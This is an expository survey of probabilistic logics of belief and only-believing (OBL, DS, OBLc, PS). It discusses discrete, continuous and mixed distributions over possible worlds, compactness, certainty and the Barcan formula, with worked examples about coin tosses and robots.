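Suppose d gives every world weight 1. If the language had only n atomic sentences, this would be a natural choice for an agent that favours no world over another. The weights would add up to 2ⁿ, and each world would have probability 1/2ⁿ.

The same function does not work when there are infinitely many worlds. Any k worlds have a total weight of k, so bound(d, W, b) fails for every b. It follows that equal(d, W, b) fails for every b, and norm(d, V, r) fails for every V and r. If the agent's epistemic state contains this d, B(α: r) is false for every sentence α and every number r. For example, the agent does not believe ∀x(x = x) to degree 1 or its negation to degree 0. Including other distributions in the state does not help, because the truth rule requires norm to hold for all of them.

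The weights may have no finite total even if only countably many worlds have positive weight. For example, only countably many series of tosses contain finitely many heads, but if each of them has weight 1, there is no such total. If every world has weight 0, the total is 0, which norm excludes by requiring b ≠ 0. A continuous distribution gives each single world weight 0, so an agent that took its weights from one would have no degrees of belief in OBL.

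Belle and colleagues keep functions without a total in their logic, so some of their results need the premise that the agent believes tautologies (Ktrue). For example, an agent that does not believe α to degree r is certain of this only if Ktrue holds. Belle and colleagues add that one can restrict the logic to measurable epistemic states, which would have the same effect as the axiom of Bacchus and colleagues.

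An empty epistemic state has the opposite defect, because any condition on all of its distributions holds trivially and the agent therefore believes everything to every degree. In *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2024) give the example of an agent that believes p to degree 0.1 and also to degree 0.2. They allow only non-empty sets of distributions with total 1, and argue that the logic loses no expressive power. This is better than assuming Ktrue in each theorem, since the excluded states do not describe anything we would recognise as belief.

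### Why an epistemic state is a set of distributions

If an epistemic state contained only one distribution with a total, the agent would have an exact degree of belief in every sentence, and would be certain what that degree was. Feng and Lakemeyer reject this as counterintuitive. With several distributions, the agent has a degree of belief in α only if they all give α the same degree. If one distribution gives rain 0.3 and another gives it 0.6, the agent has no degree of belief in rain, but is still certain that it will either rain or not.

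Such an agent should believe in rain to degree at least 0.3. Belle and colleagues introduce sentences of this kind, but their definition is too strict. It makes "α has degree at least r" true when B(α: r′) is true for some r′ ≥ r, and no single r′ fits both distributions in the example.

This also undermines their result that an agent that believes "everything is P" to degree r believes "n is P" to degree at least r. Suppose two distributions both give "everything is P" degree 0.5, but one gives "n is P" degree 0.5 and the other gives it degree 1. By their definition, the agent does not believe "n is P" to degree at least 0.5. Checking the inequality separately for each distribution would fix both the definition and the result.

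### Only-believing

A knowledge base lists what an agent believes, but it rarely lists everything the agent has no opinion about. In 1990 Levesque introduced an operator O for "this is all the agent knows". A sentence with this operator implies both what the agent believes and what it has no opinion about. OBL extends the operator to degrees of belief. The sentence O(α₁: r₁, …, αₖ: rₖ) is true if the epistemic state contains exactly the distributions that give each αᵢ degree rᵢ.

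Suppose all an agent believes is that it will rain, to degree 0.6. Its state then contains every distribution that assigns 0.6 to rain. All of these assign 0.4 to "it will not rain", so the agent believes that to degree 0.4. But some assign 1 to "the shop is open" and others assign 0, so the agent has no degree of belief in it. B(rain: 0.6) alone would not imply this lack of belief, because an agent with that belief might also have beliefs about the shop.

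A knowledge base can combine certain and uncertain information. Suppose all an agent believes is that at least one of two switches is on, with certainty, and that the left one is on, to degree 0.7. The remaining 0.3 must lie on worlds where only the right switch is on, so the agent believes to degree 0.3 that only the right one is on. But it has no single degree of belief that the right switch is on, because that degree could be anything from 0.3 to 1, depending on how much of the 0.7 lies on worlds where both are on.

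OBL can also use only-believing to represent an agent that knows nothing except tautologies. The sentence O(true) represents the agent's ignorance with the set of all weight functions that have a total, and every world has positive weight under some of them. Equal weights on all worlds cannot represent this ignorance because they have no total.

Belle and colleagues mention another option, the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most even distribution compatible with the knowledge base. Suppose the agent knows only that at least one of two switches is on. If we consider only those switches, the principle gives each of the three remaining possibilities a probability of 1/3, so the agent believes to degree 2/3 that the left switch is on. In OBL the agent has no degree of belief about the left switch, which Belle and colleagues consider closer to what "all I know" means.

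### Adding actions

In *Reasoning about Probabilities in Unbounded First-Order Dynamical Domains*, Belle and Lakemeyer (2017) extended OBL to actions and sensing in a logic called DS. They wanted to recover most of what Bacchus and colleagues could express, but using possible worlds instead of axioms, because proofs from the axioms are laborious. For example, if knowing α guarantees knowing β or knowing γ, does it guarantee one of the two in particular? They report that such questions take several pages to settle even without probabilities.

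A world in DS fixes the truth value of every atomic sentence now and after each finite sequence of actions. The agent may not know which actions took place, so its degrees of belief come from pairs (w, z), where w is a world and z is a sequence of actions that the agent cannot tell apart from the one it intended. The weight of a pair is the product of d(w) and the likelihoods in w of the actions in z. Belle and Lakemeyer apply the conditions of OBL with these weights in place of d(w).

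In an example by Liu and Belle, a robot may be holding object A, object B, both or neither, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.25. It tries to pick up A, but with likelihood 0.5 it picks up B instead, and it cannot tell which happened. Picking up A leaves the robot holding A unless it was holding only B before. Picking up B always leaves it without A. Three combinations of starting possibility and action therefore end with the robot holding A, each with weight 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Adding these weights gives a degree of belief of 0.375 that it is holding A, down from 0.5 before the attempt.

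Because actions have likelihoods of their own, DS can represent some random processes with very few worlds. Suppose each toss of a fair coin is an action with two versions, heads and tails, each with likelihood 0.5. Even if d puts all its weight on a single world, after n tosses there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of actions, each with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the agent treats the coin as fair no matter how often it tosses it. In OBL, a world fixes the result of every toss in an endless series, so if the tosses are fair and independent, each world has probability zero. Action sequences in DS are always finite, so the agent has no beliefs about how an endless series of such tosses will turn out.

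Belle and Lakemeyer prove that a sentence in the shared vocabulary of OBL and DS is valid in one logic exactly when it is valid in the other. They also prove that, after any sequence of actions, an agent that believes α to degree r is certain that it does. The second result requires indistinguishability between actions to be an equivalence relation, so if the agent cannot tell a from b and cannot tell b from c, it cannot tell a from c.

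*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) applies DS to robot programming. A programmer writes a simple program as if actions always succeeded, and maps each of its actions to a more detailed program that allows for noise. Hofmann gives conditions under which the simple and detailed programs are equivalent, so that ordinary planning methods can work with the simple one.

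### Beliefs about other agents

Feng and Lakemeyer extend OBL to several agents. To form beliefs about what agent 2 believes, agent 1 distributes weight over pairs of a world and an epistemic state of agent 2. Suppose agent 1 gives weight 0.7 to a pair where agent 2 is certain that a coin is fair, and 0.3 to a pair with the same world where agent 2 is not certain. Agent 1 is then certain about the coin itself, but believes only to degree 0.7 that agent 2 is certain it is fair.

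There are far more of these pairs than worlds, because each epistemic state is a set of functions defined on uncountably many worlds. The countability theorem still holds, with the same proof, because the proof depends only on the weights. Each of agent 1's distributions can therefore give positive weight to at most countably many of agent 2's epistemic states.

Agent 2 may also have beliefs about agent 1's beliefs, and so on without end. Feng and Lakemeyer avoid a circular definition by building the pairs in stages and giving the operator O a depth. If p is all that agent 1 believes up to depth 1, agent 1 may or may not know that agent 2 knows q. But if p is all that agent 1 believes up to depth 2, it follows that agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows q.

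### Computing degrees of belief

These definitions determine an agent's degrees of belief but provide no general method for calculating them. Liu and Belle use algebraic model counting to calculate them in a restricted case. The user attaches a label to each atomic sentence and to its negation. For each world where a given formula is true, a program multiplies the labels of the atomic sentences and negations that are true in that world. It then adds up the products from all these worlds. If the labels are probabilities, the result is the probability of the formula. If they are truth values, with "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition, the result shows whether the formula can be true.

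Suppose a robot believes to degree 0.8 that it is holding A and to degree 0.6 that it is holding B, believes that the two are independent, and believes nothing else. It then believes to degree 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 that it is holding both. The method evaluates beliefs about beliefs starting with the innermost. To check whether the robot believes to degree 0.8 that "I am holding A, and I believe to degree 0.48 that I am holding both", the program first confirms the inner belief and replaces it with "true". That leaves "I am holding A", which the robot believes to degree 0.8. Liu and Belle prove that this procedure gives correct answers for every knowledge base of this form, and extend it to a version of DS with finitely many actions.

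A program can translate the knowledge base into a circuit once, which may take exponential time, and then answer each query in polynomial time. Liu and Belle had not yet implemented the procedure for epistemic reasoning. The procedure requires a fixed, finite set of atomic sentences, so there are finitely many worlds and the weights always have a total, as in the logic of Gabaldon and Lakemeyer. Liu and Belle describe an earlier method for DS that covers more cases, including sensing, but it produces formulas with infinite sums that no algorithm can evaluate in general.

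Two other successors of OBL, OBLc by Feng and colleagues and its extension PS by Liu and colleagues, keep the infinite language but define belief with probability measures on sets of worlds instead of sums over worlds. An agent's distributions can therefore also be continuous or mixed.

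## Which beliefs can no discrete distribution represent?

Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent. For every n, it then believes in each pattern of results for the first n tosses to degree 1/2ⁿ, such as 1/4 for HH and 1/8 for HTH. No discrete distribution has all these probabilities, because they give every world probability zero. For example, if a world had probability 0.001, the pattern of its first ten results would have a probability of at least 0.001, which is more than 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024.

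If an agent gives a world weight 0.001, it must give the pattern of that world's first 100 tosses a probability of at least 0.001, which is over 10²⁷ times the pattern's probability with a fair coin. Every agent with a discrete distribution overrates some patterns in this way, by a factor that grows without limit as the number of tosses increases.

An agent can have infinitely many beliefs and still have a discrete distribution. For example, it can believe for every n that toss n lands heads to degree 1/2 by giving weight 1/2 to the world with only heads and 1/2 to the world with only tails. This agent thinks all tosses land the same way, so it gives HT probability zero. The beliefs about patterns rule out this distribution because they require the tosses to be independent.

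### Every finite part is satisfiable

One set of sentences gives each pattern of n tosses degree 1/2ⁿ, for all n. In any finite selection of these sentences, the longest pattern has some number N of tosses. We can give weight 1/2ᴺ to each of the 2ᴺ worlds that have only tails after toss N. For N = 2, these are HHTTT…, HTTTT…, THTTT… and TTTTT…, with weight 1/4 each. Each pattern of n ≤ N tosses then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the selected sentences are all true.

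Logicians call such a set finitely satisfiable but not satisfiable, because each finite part fits some discrete distribution but the whole set fits none. This cannot happen in ordinary propositional logic, where, by the compactness theorem, a set of sentences is satisfiable if all its finite parts are. In OBL, compactness fails for sentences with quantifiers. If the language has a name for every toss, the set containing "some toss lands tails" and, for each n, "toss n lands heads" is inconsistent, although all its finite parts are consistent. The fair coin shows that compactness fails in OBL even for beliefs about sentences without quantifiers.

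If we leave aside the empty epistemic state, a contradiction follows from the full set of beliefs about the coin, but not from any finite subset of them. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound system of finite proofs can derive everything that follows from an infinite knowledge base in OBL.

### Distances and measurement errors

Beliefs about real-valued quantities can also rule out every discrete distribution. Suppose a robot believes that its distance from a wall is between 10 and 11, with the probability spread evenly. Each exact distance then has probability zero, and so does every world.

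A normal distribution of sensor errors also leaves no world with positive weight. If the variance is 1, the density never exceeds 0.4. An interval of length m therefore has a probability of at most 0.4m, so it cannot contain a world with positive weight m.

We can describe any distribution of h by the probability that h ≤ x, as a function of x. This function jumps at each value of h that has positive probability, and the size of the jump is that probability. For a discrete distribution over worlds, the jumps sum to 1, because each world in the support has one value of h. The function has no jumps in the two examples above, and only a single jump of 0.2, at zero, for the mixed distribution for rainfall, so no discrete distribution can represent any of the three.

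### Finite lists of beliefs

In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988) study a language for statements such as "the probability of E₁ is at least twice the probability of E₂". In the basic version, E₁ and E₂ are propositional sentences, and every sentence has a probability. If any probability distribution satisfies a finite set of these statements, some discrete distribution does too.

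To see why, suppose that some distribution, perhaps a continuous one, satisfies a finite set of statements. These statements mention only finitely many atomic sentences, say n. We can sort the worlds into 2ⁿ groups according to which of these atomic sentences are true, then choose one world from each group and give it the probability of the whole group. The resulting discrete distribution agrees with the original on every sentence built from those n atomic sentences.

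The small-model theorem for this language gives a much smaller upper bound on the number of worlds: a satisfiable formula has a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. The proof treats the weights of the groups as unknowns. Each of k statements puts a linear condition on the weights, which must also sum to 1. If a condition is an inequality, it can be replaced by an equation that fixes the linear expression at its current value. By a standard result of linear algebra, if k + 1 linear equations have a nonnegative solution, they have one in which at most k + 1 unknowns are positive.

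For instance, suppose ten statements each give one of ten coin tosses probability 1/2 of landing heads. There are 1024 possible patterns of heads and tails, but the theorem's proof guarantees a model with at most 11 worlds. Two equally likely worlds are enough, one with ten heads and one with ten tails. But the tosses always match in this small model, whereas an agent who thinks the coin is fair would believe they are independent. The model with one world for each pattern satisfies the ten statements and also preserves the agent's other beliefs.

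Small models also make a proposed solution easy to check, because a computer only has to examine a few weights. *Sharpening complexity results in quantified probability logic* reports that satisfiability is NP-complete for the language of linear conditions on probabilities, so a computer can check a solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The sorting argument applies even to sentences with quantifiers, such as "every toss lands heads", provided they contain no belief operators. Any k such sentences divide the worlds into at most 2ᵏ groups, and a discrete distribution can assign each group's probability to a single world in that group. So for any agent's distribution and any finite list of such sentences, some discrete distribution gives exactly the same degrees of belief in those sentences.

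### Quantifying over beliefs

A discrete distribution is no longer guaranteed to represent a finite list of beliefs when a quantifier stands outside the probability, because a single sentence of the form "For every x, the probability of U(x) is …" can make infinitely many statements. Joseph Halpern developed a logic that allows such sentences, with quantifiers over objects and real numbers. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) defines this logic using discrete distributions over possible worlds.

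A single sentence of this logic separates discrete distributions from the rest:

Some U(x) has positive probability, and whenever U(x) has positive probability, there are y and z such that U(y) and U(z) divide U(x) into two parts of equal probability.

"Divide" means that, with probability one, U(x) is true exactly when U(y) or U(z) is, and U(y) and U(z) are not both true. For a fair coin, let x stand for any finite pattern and let U(x) mean that the series of tosses begins with x. The sentence is then true because every pattern divides in two, as HT divides into HTH and HTT.

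The sentence is false under any discrete distribution. If U(x) has positive probability, it is true in some world with positive weight m. One of its two halves must also be true in that world, and so must one of the halves of that half. After n divisions, the proposition that is true in that world has probability at most 1/2ⁿ. For large n this is less than m, which is impossible because any proposition true in that world has probability at least m. The negation of the sentence is therefore valid if all distributions are discrete, but not if continuous ones are allowed.

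It does not make those laws easy to find. Speranski and Grefenshtein restate results that Martín Abadi and Halpern published in 1994 for discrete distributions. In ordinary first-order logic, a program can list all the valid sentences, even though no program can decide for every sentence whether it is valid. In Halpern's logic, no program can even list them. With only one predicate U, deciding validity is as hard as deciding the truth of all statements that begin "for every collection of sets of whole numbers" and go on to quantify only over whole numbers and sets of them. (The technical term is Π²₁-complete.)

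This difficulty arises roughly because the things that x ranges over can be uncountable. If we number the worlds in the support 1, 2, 3, …, each proposition U(x) picks out a set of these numbers, and uncountably many things can together pick out any collection of such sets. If there are at most countably many things and worlds, the problem is easier, but still as hard as deciding every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Speranski and Grefenshtein prove that both results hold even without addition or multiplication of probabilities. However, Abadi and Halpern found that validity becomes decidable if the number of things has a fixed upper limit, as in many applications.

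### How close a discrete distribution can come

For any distribution of a single quantity h and any whole number n, some discrete distribution matches the probability of every interval to within 1/n. Its n points are the values x at which the probability of h ≤ x first reaches 1/(2n), 3/(2n), 5/(2n) and so on, and each point has weight 1/n. If several points coincide, their weights add up.

For the robot's distance and n = 10, the points are 10.05, 10.15, …, 10.95, and each has weight 0.1. The interval from 10.1 to 10.4 contains three of them, so it gets its correct probability of 0.3. The interval from 10.05 to 10.15, including both ends, gets 0.2 instead of 0.1, and this error of 0.1 is the largest possible for any interval. With a thousand points, no interval would be off by more than 0.001, which is accurate enough for most practical purposes.

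But the approximation can't be close for all sets of values at once. Together, the ten points have probability 1 under the discrete distribution and 0 under the even spread, so the robot with ten points would be certain that its distance is one of ten exact numbers. Adding more points does not help, because any discrete distribution puts all its probability on a countable set of values, and a continuous distribution of h gives any such set probability zero.

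Discrete distributions can approximate an agent's beliefs sentence by sentence, because there are only countably many sentences. We can list all sentences without belief operators and choose, for each n, a discrete distribution that matches the agent's degrees of belief in the first n of them. For any given sentence on the list, all but finitely many of these distributions then give exactly the agent's degree of belief. But if the agent thinks that the coin is fair, none of them matches its degrees of belief in every sentence.

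### Integrating over values

*Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus* (Belle and Levesque, 2013) extended the robot logic of Bacchus and colleagues to continuous distributions. Nobody knew how to integrate over situations, so Belle and Levesque integrated over the values of finitely many quantities, such as the robot's distance h from a wall and its position v along the wall.

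They assume that there is exactly one initial situation for every combination of values. Adding up the weights of initial situations is then the same as adding up weights over combinations of values. For real-valued quantities, the number p that the agent assigns to a situation becomes a density, and an integral replaces the sum:

degree of belief in φ = (integral of p over the values for which φ is true) ÷ (integral of p over all values)

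In their example, h has density 0.1 between 2 and 12, and v has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 16. The robot believes h ≤ 9 to degree 0.7, and believes to degree 0 that h is 3, 4 or 7. It also believes h > 7v to degree about 0.6, although the modeller never specified a distribution for that comparison.

Different situations may have the same values after an action. If the wall stops the robot, a move of 4 units towards it leads to h = 0 from both h = 3 and h = 4. Belle and Levesque therefore keep integrating over the initial values and check, for each combination, whether φ is true after the actions. This avoids working out by hand how the density changes with every move.

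Some densities do not have the kind of integral that Belle and Levesque use to compute degrees of belief. Their example is a density that has one positive value when a quantity is rational and is zero otherwise. The formula then gives the agent no degrees of belief. This version also requires sensors to have continuous readings and actions that change the world to have deterministic effects. They left noisy actions and discrete sensors to a longer paper.

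The more serious limit is that the language has only finitely many quantities, while an endless series of tosses needs one for each toss. A modeller could get around this for the coin by using a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and letting its nth binary digit stand for toss n, since those digits behave like independent fair tosses. But Belle and Levesque wrote that they had "as yet no good ideas about how to deal with" infinitely many quantities in general.

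### Measures on worlds

OBLc, the 2023 logic of Feng and colleagues, avoids both sums and integrals over worlds in its definition of belief. Each distribution in the agent's epistemic state consists of a σ-algebra 𝒲 of measurable sets of worlds and a probability measure μ on it. The truth rule for belief is:

e, w ⊨ B(α: r) if and only if, for every pair (𝒲, μ) in e, the set of worlds where α is true belongs to 𝒲 and has probability r under μ

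Every measure gives the set of all worlds probability 1, so the agent believes tautologies to degree 1. Feng and colleagues need nothing like the conditions in OBL that check whether the weights have a total. The usual measure for a fair coin satisfies all the sentences about patterns of tosses. One sentence can describe a whole distribution of h by giving the degree of belief in h ≤ x for every x.

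OBLc still lacks compactness. Suppose "winner" names the winning ticket in the whole-number lottery, and an agent gives each ticket probability zero of winning. Any finite subset of these beliefs is satisfiable, because a ticket it doesn't mention can win, but countable additivity rules out the whole set.

If the set of worlds where α is true is not in 𝒲, then B(α: r) is false for every r, and the agent has no degree of belief in α or in its negation. Suppose the only measurable sets are "it rains", "it does not rain", the set of all worlds and the empty set, and rain has probability 0.6. The agent is then certain that the shop is either open or not, but has no degree of belief that it is open. In OBL, an agent lacks a degree of belief when its distributions disagree or have no total, but here an agent with a single distribution can lack one.

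Feng and colleagues require each measure to be complete, which means that every subset of a set with probability zero is measurable and has probability zero. Without this rule, an agent could be certain that it will rain and still have no degree of belief in "it will rain or the shop is open", because the set of worlds where that second sentence is true might not be measurable. With the rule, an agent who is certain of a sentence is also certain of everything it entails.

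Ordinary questions can also give rise to sets that are not measurable. Feng and colleagues describe a particle whose position at each time t has a normal distribution with mean t and variance 1. Suppose we take the smallest complete σ-algebra that makes every statement about the particle's position at a single time measurable. The set of worlds in which the particle is at position 0 at some time is then not measurable, because it depends on uncountably many times, while each measurable set depends on only countably many, apart from sets of probability zero.

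This leaves the sentence without a probability. A measurable set of worlds depends on only countably many times, and its worlds can place the particle anywhere at all other times. So if the answer is "yes" in every world in the set, each of those worlds must have the particle at 0 at one of the countably many times. Each exact position has probability zero at each time, so the set has probability zero. The answer can't be "no" in every world of a nonempty measurable set, because the particle might be at 0 at some other time. If the sentence had a probability, the largest probabilities of a "yes" set and a "no" set would add up to 1, but both are zero.

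Another distribution gives the same probabilities for the particle's position at each single time, and also gives a probability that the particle is ever at 0. Let the particle's position at each time t be t + Z, where Z is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the same Z applies at every time. If t can be any real number, the particle is at 0 when t = −Z, so the agent is certain that this happens at some time. A modeller who uses continuous distributions has to settle such questions separately, whereas a discrete distribution gives every sentence a probability.

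When α is itself about belief, the truth rule in OBLc evaluates it using one distribution at a time, while OBL uses the whole epistemic state. Suppose an agent's epistemic state contains two distributions, one giving rain a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6. The agent does not believe to degree 0.3 that it will rain. In OBL it would be certain that it lacks this belief, but in OBLc it is not, because the first distribution on its own gives rain a probability of 0.3.

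In exchange, OBLc can describe what each distribution is like. The sentence K(B(rain: 0.3) ∨ B(rain: 0.6)) is true of this agent, although neither disjunct is. To say that h has a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, a modeller can likewise write that the agent is certain that a single mean and variance give the right degree of belief in h ≤ x for every x. Feng and colleagues' formula puts "for every x" first, which allows a different mean and variance for each x, so it is true of any single distribution that gives every statement h ≤ x a probability strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not that distribution is normal.

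### Adding noisy actions

PS, by Liu and colleagues, extends OBLc to actions. Suppose the robot believes that its distance from the wall is uniformly distributed between 10 and 11, and it tries to move 2 units closer. The distance it actually moves, which it cannot observe, is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1. The possible outcomes are uncountable, so the logic treats their likelihoods as densities and requires them to integrate to 1. It also sums over any discrete outcomes.

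To find the robot's degree of belief that h ≤ 9 after the move, we first find the probability of h ≤ 9 in each world. If the robot started at 10, it must have moved at least 1 unit, which has probability 0.84. If it started at 11, it must have moved at least 2, which has probability 0.5. Averaging over all starting points gives 0.6844. The robot's belief is the same even if it actually moved 2.1 units.

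In some worlds, the set of outcomes that make a sentence true may not be measurable. PS then uses an outer measure, the smallest probability of any measurable set that contains these outcomes, and an inner measure, the largest probability of any measurable set within them. The agent believes the sentence to degree r only if both measures average to r over the worlds, for every distribution in its epistemic state. This is possible only if the worlds where the two measures differ have total probability zero. An agent can therefore still have a degree of belief in the sentence if the unmeasurable sets occur only in worlds with total probability zero.

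Like OBLc, PS allows infinitely many quantities. In one example, there are infinitely many boxes, and the number of balls in each has a Poisson distribution with mean 6. The robot then sees somebody add balls but cannot tell how many, so it assigns the added number a Poisson distribution with mean 3. Afterwards, its beliefs about the number in each box follow a Poisson distribution with mean 9. These beliefs do not require a continuous distribution over worlds, because the robot might think that every box contains the same number of balls. If it thinks the boxes are independent, however, the argument for the coin applies, and every world has probability zero.

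### A robot that reaches the wall

A mixed distribution can arise even when an agent starts with a continuous one. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the robot's starting distance from the wall is again uniformly distributed between 10 and 11 units. The robot then moves exactly 10.5 units towards the wall, or stops at the wall if it gets there first.

| Distance before the move | Distance after the move | Probability |
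|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10.5 to 11 | between 0 and 0.5 | 0.5, spread evenly |

The robot now believes h = 0 to degree 0.5. For any x from 0 to 0.5, it believes h ≤ x to degree 0.5 + x, so its degree of belief that h ≤ 0.2 is 0.7. A discrete distribution can't represent these beliefs because half the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A continuous distribution of h can't either, because the other half is at zero. The ten-point approximation does quite well here. Five of its points end up at 0 and the other five at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.45, so it also gives h ≤ 0.2 a probability of 0.7. But it assigns a probability of 0, instead of 0.05, to h being strictly between 0 and 0.05.

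Each single world still has probability zero after the move, because the 0.5 is spread over uncountably many worlds with different starting distances.

Liu and colleagues write that Belle and Levesque's logic cannot express such a mixed distribution. This is true of an agent's initial beliefs, which must come from a density over the real-valued quantities. But Belle and Levesque derive a mixed distribution after a move. In their example, the robot starts between 2 and 12 units from the wall, moves 4 units towards it, and then believes h = 0 to degree 0.2. A modeller who wants to start with a mixed distribution could therefore start the model one move earlier.

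The robot's final beliefs depend on the order of its moves. If Belle and Levesque's robot moves 4 units closer to the wall and then backs away by 4 units, it believes h = 4 to degree 0.2, because every world in which it reached the wall now has h = 4. If it backs away first and then moves closer, the wall never stops it, and it believes h = 4 to degree 0.

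## Is certainty the same as truth in every world that carries weight?

Most logics of belief use no numbers. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* starts from the standard semantics, in which each world has a set of accessible worlds, the ones the agent considers possible when it is in that world. The agent believes a sentence if the sentence is true in all of them. If it is raining in every accessible world but the shop is open in only some, the agent believes that it is raining and has no belief about whether the shop is open.

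Certainty means probability one. Whether it can also mean truth in every accessible world depends on the agent's distribution.

### The support as an accessible set

Suppose the agent has a discrete distribution P with support S. If a proposition A is true in every world in S, then all the weight lies on worlds where A is true, so P(A) = 1. If A is false in some world in S with weight m > 0, then P(A) is at most 1 − m. So the agent is certain of exactly the propositions that are true in every world in S, and S serves as the accessible set.

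Under a continuous distribution, each world has probability zero, so for every world w the agent is certain that w is not the actual world. An accessible set would therefore have to leave out every world and so be empty. But every proposition is true throughout the empty set, even a contradiction, and the agent is not certain of contradictions. So no accessible set works for all propositions. Whichever world is actual, the agent is also certain of the false proposition that this world is not actual.

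The equivalence also fails for mixed distributions. In the rainfall example, if worlds specify only h, the agent is certain that h does not equal any given nonzero value. An accessible set could therefore contain only the world where h = 0. The agent would then be certain of a dry day, but its degree of belief in a dry day is only 0.2.

More generally, suppose each world is measurable and some set E works as an accessible set for all measurable propositions. E cannot contain a world of weight zero, because the agent is certain that such a world is not actual. So E lies inside the support, which is countable and therefore measurable. Since the support contains E, the agent must be certain that the actual world is in the support. All the probability then lies on countably many worlds, so the distribution is discrete.

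If an agent believes whatever is true throughout a set of accessible worlds, it also believes the conjunction of any number of its beliefs, because a conjunction is true throughout the set if all its parts are. Friedman and Halpern point out that if belief required only a probability above 1/2, an agent could believe two sentences but not their conjunction. With a fair die, for example, "neither 1 nor 2" has probability 2/3, and so does "neither 3 nor 4", but both are true only if the die shows 5 or 6, which has probability 1/3.

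| Definition of belief | Beliefs the agent can always combine |
|---|---|
| Probability above 1/2 | Not even two |
| Probability one, with additivity only for finitely many sets | Any finite number |
| Probability one, with countable additivity | Any countable number |
| Probability one, with a discrete distribution | Any number |

A conjunction of certainties is false only in worlds where at least one of its parts is false. Each part is false on a set of worlds with probability zero, and by countable additivity the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. Without that axiom, an agent facing the whole-number lottery can be certain, for each ticket, that it will lose, although some ticket will win. A discrete distribution is completely additive, so the union of even uncountably many sets of probability zero has probability zero.

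### An accessible set for sentences

There are uncountably many propositions of the form "w is not the actual world", but an agent has only countably many sentences to be certain of. So even a continuous distribution has an accessible set if we consider only certainty about sentences.

Let E be the set of worlds where every sentence the agent is certain of is true. Each of these sentences is false only in a set of worlds with probability zero. There are countably many sentences, so the union of these sets also has probability zero, and E has probability one. Conversely, the agent is certain of any measurable sentence that is true throughout E, because its probability is at least that of E. In OBLc, any sentence true throughout E is measurable because the measures are complete.

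For an agent that considers a coin fair and its tosses independent, E depends on the language. Without quantifiers, each sentence concerns finitely many tosses, and each pattern of those tosses has positive probability. The agent is therefore certain only of tautologies, and E contains all worlds. If the language has quantifiers and equality, the agent is also certain, for every k, that at least k tosses land heads and at least k land tails. E then consists of the series with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails.

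E can be a strange set. In OBLc, a robot with an evenly spread distribution for its distance from the wall is certain, for every computable number c, that its distance is not c. In every world in E, then, the distance is a number whose digits no program can produce. If we add a name for one of those distances to the language, the robot is also certain that this is not the true distance, and E shrinks. With a discrete distribution, any proposition is certain exactly when it is true in every world in the support, so this still holds when we add new sentences.

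### Distributions that jointly cover all worlds

A discrete distribution gives positive weight to countably many worlds, but an epistemic state in OBL can contain many distributions. An agent is certain of α if every distribution in the state gives α probability one, which means that α is true in every world that has positive weight in at least one of them. These worlds form the accessible set, which can be uncountable.

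Suppose an agent believes in each pattern of the first ten tosses to degree 1/1024. Let its epistemic state consist of every distribution that gives weight 1/1024 to exactly one world for each pattern. Any world can be the one given weight for its pattern, so every world has positive weight under some distribution in the state. The agent therefore rules out no world, even though it treats the first ten tosses as fair. It has no degree of belief about toss 11, because the probability of heads on that toss varies across the distributions. The same construction works for any finite number of tosses, but not for all the tosses, because no discrete distribution makes them all fair and independent.

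Belle and colleagues use the union of supports to recover OL, Levesque's 1990 logic of only-knowing. An epistemic state in OL is a set of worlds. The agent believes what is true in all of them, and α is all it believes if the set contains exactly the worlds where α is true. Let e be a state of OBL in which every distribution has a total, and let e′ be the set of worlds to which at least one distribution in e gives positive weight. By Lemma 11, a sentence that both logics share is true under e in OBL exactly when it is true under e′ in OL.

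Lemma 10 goes in the opposite direction. For any set of worlds, however large, the state containing all distributions that put their whole weight on that set makes the same shared sentences true. From the two lemmas, Belle and colleagues derive Theorem 9:

A shared sentence α is valid in OL if and only if Ktrue ⊃ α is valid in OBL.

For example, suppose an agent knows only that the left or the right switch is on. In both logics, the agent then knows that some switch is on, but does not know of any particular switch that it is on.

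For sentences about certainty, Lemma 11 follows from the argument about supports. But Belle and colleagues also state it for sentences with the operator O, where it fails. Let e contain, for each world where p is true, only the distribution that puts weight 1 on that world. Then e′ is the set of all worlds where p is true, so in OL, p is all the agent believes. In OBL, p is all the agent believes only if e contains every distribution that gives p probability one, but e contains none that divide the weight between two worlds.

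We can still prove Theorem 9 as long as the language has a predicate that α does not mention. If e lacks some of the distributions on e′, no sentence of the form Oφ is true in e. We can then make the unused predicate true of everything in every world in e′. This does not affect what the agent believes in the vocabulary of α, but no sentence in that vocabulary is all the agent believes, because the agent also has beliefs about the unused predicate. The new set of worlds therefore gives α the same truth value as e does.

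### The Barcan formula

Suppose an agent is certain of each thing that it is F. Is the agent also certain that all things are F? The Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, gives a positive answer:

∀x Kα ⊃ K∀x α

The formula is valid in OBL but not in OBLc. Feng and colleagues give a counterexample in which h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and α is "h ≥ 0 or h ≠ x". The formula's converse holds in both OBL and OBLc, because "all things are F" implies that any particular thing is F.

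The formula α, "h ≥ 0 or h ≠ x", is false only when h is negative and equal to x. This is impossible if x is zero or positive, and has probability zero if x is negative. So the agent is certain of α for every real number x. But the sentence "for every x, h ≥ 0 or h ≠ x" is false whenever h is negative, because α fails when x = h. The sentence is therefore equivalent to h ≥ 0, which has probability 1/2.

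The shorter formula h ≠ x also gives a counterexample. For each real number, the agent is certain that h does not equal it, but is also certain that h equals some real number. The universal sentence "for every x, h ≠ x" therefore has probability zero.

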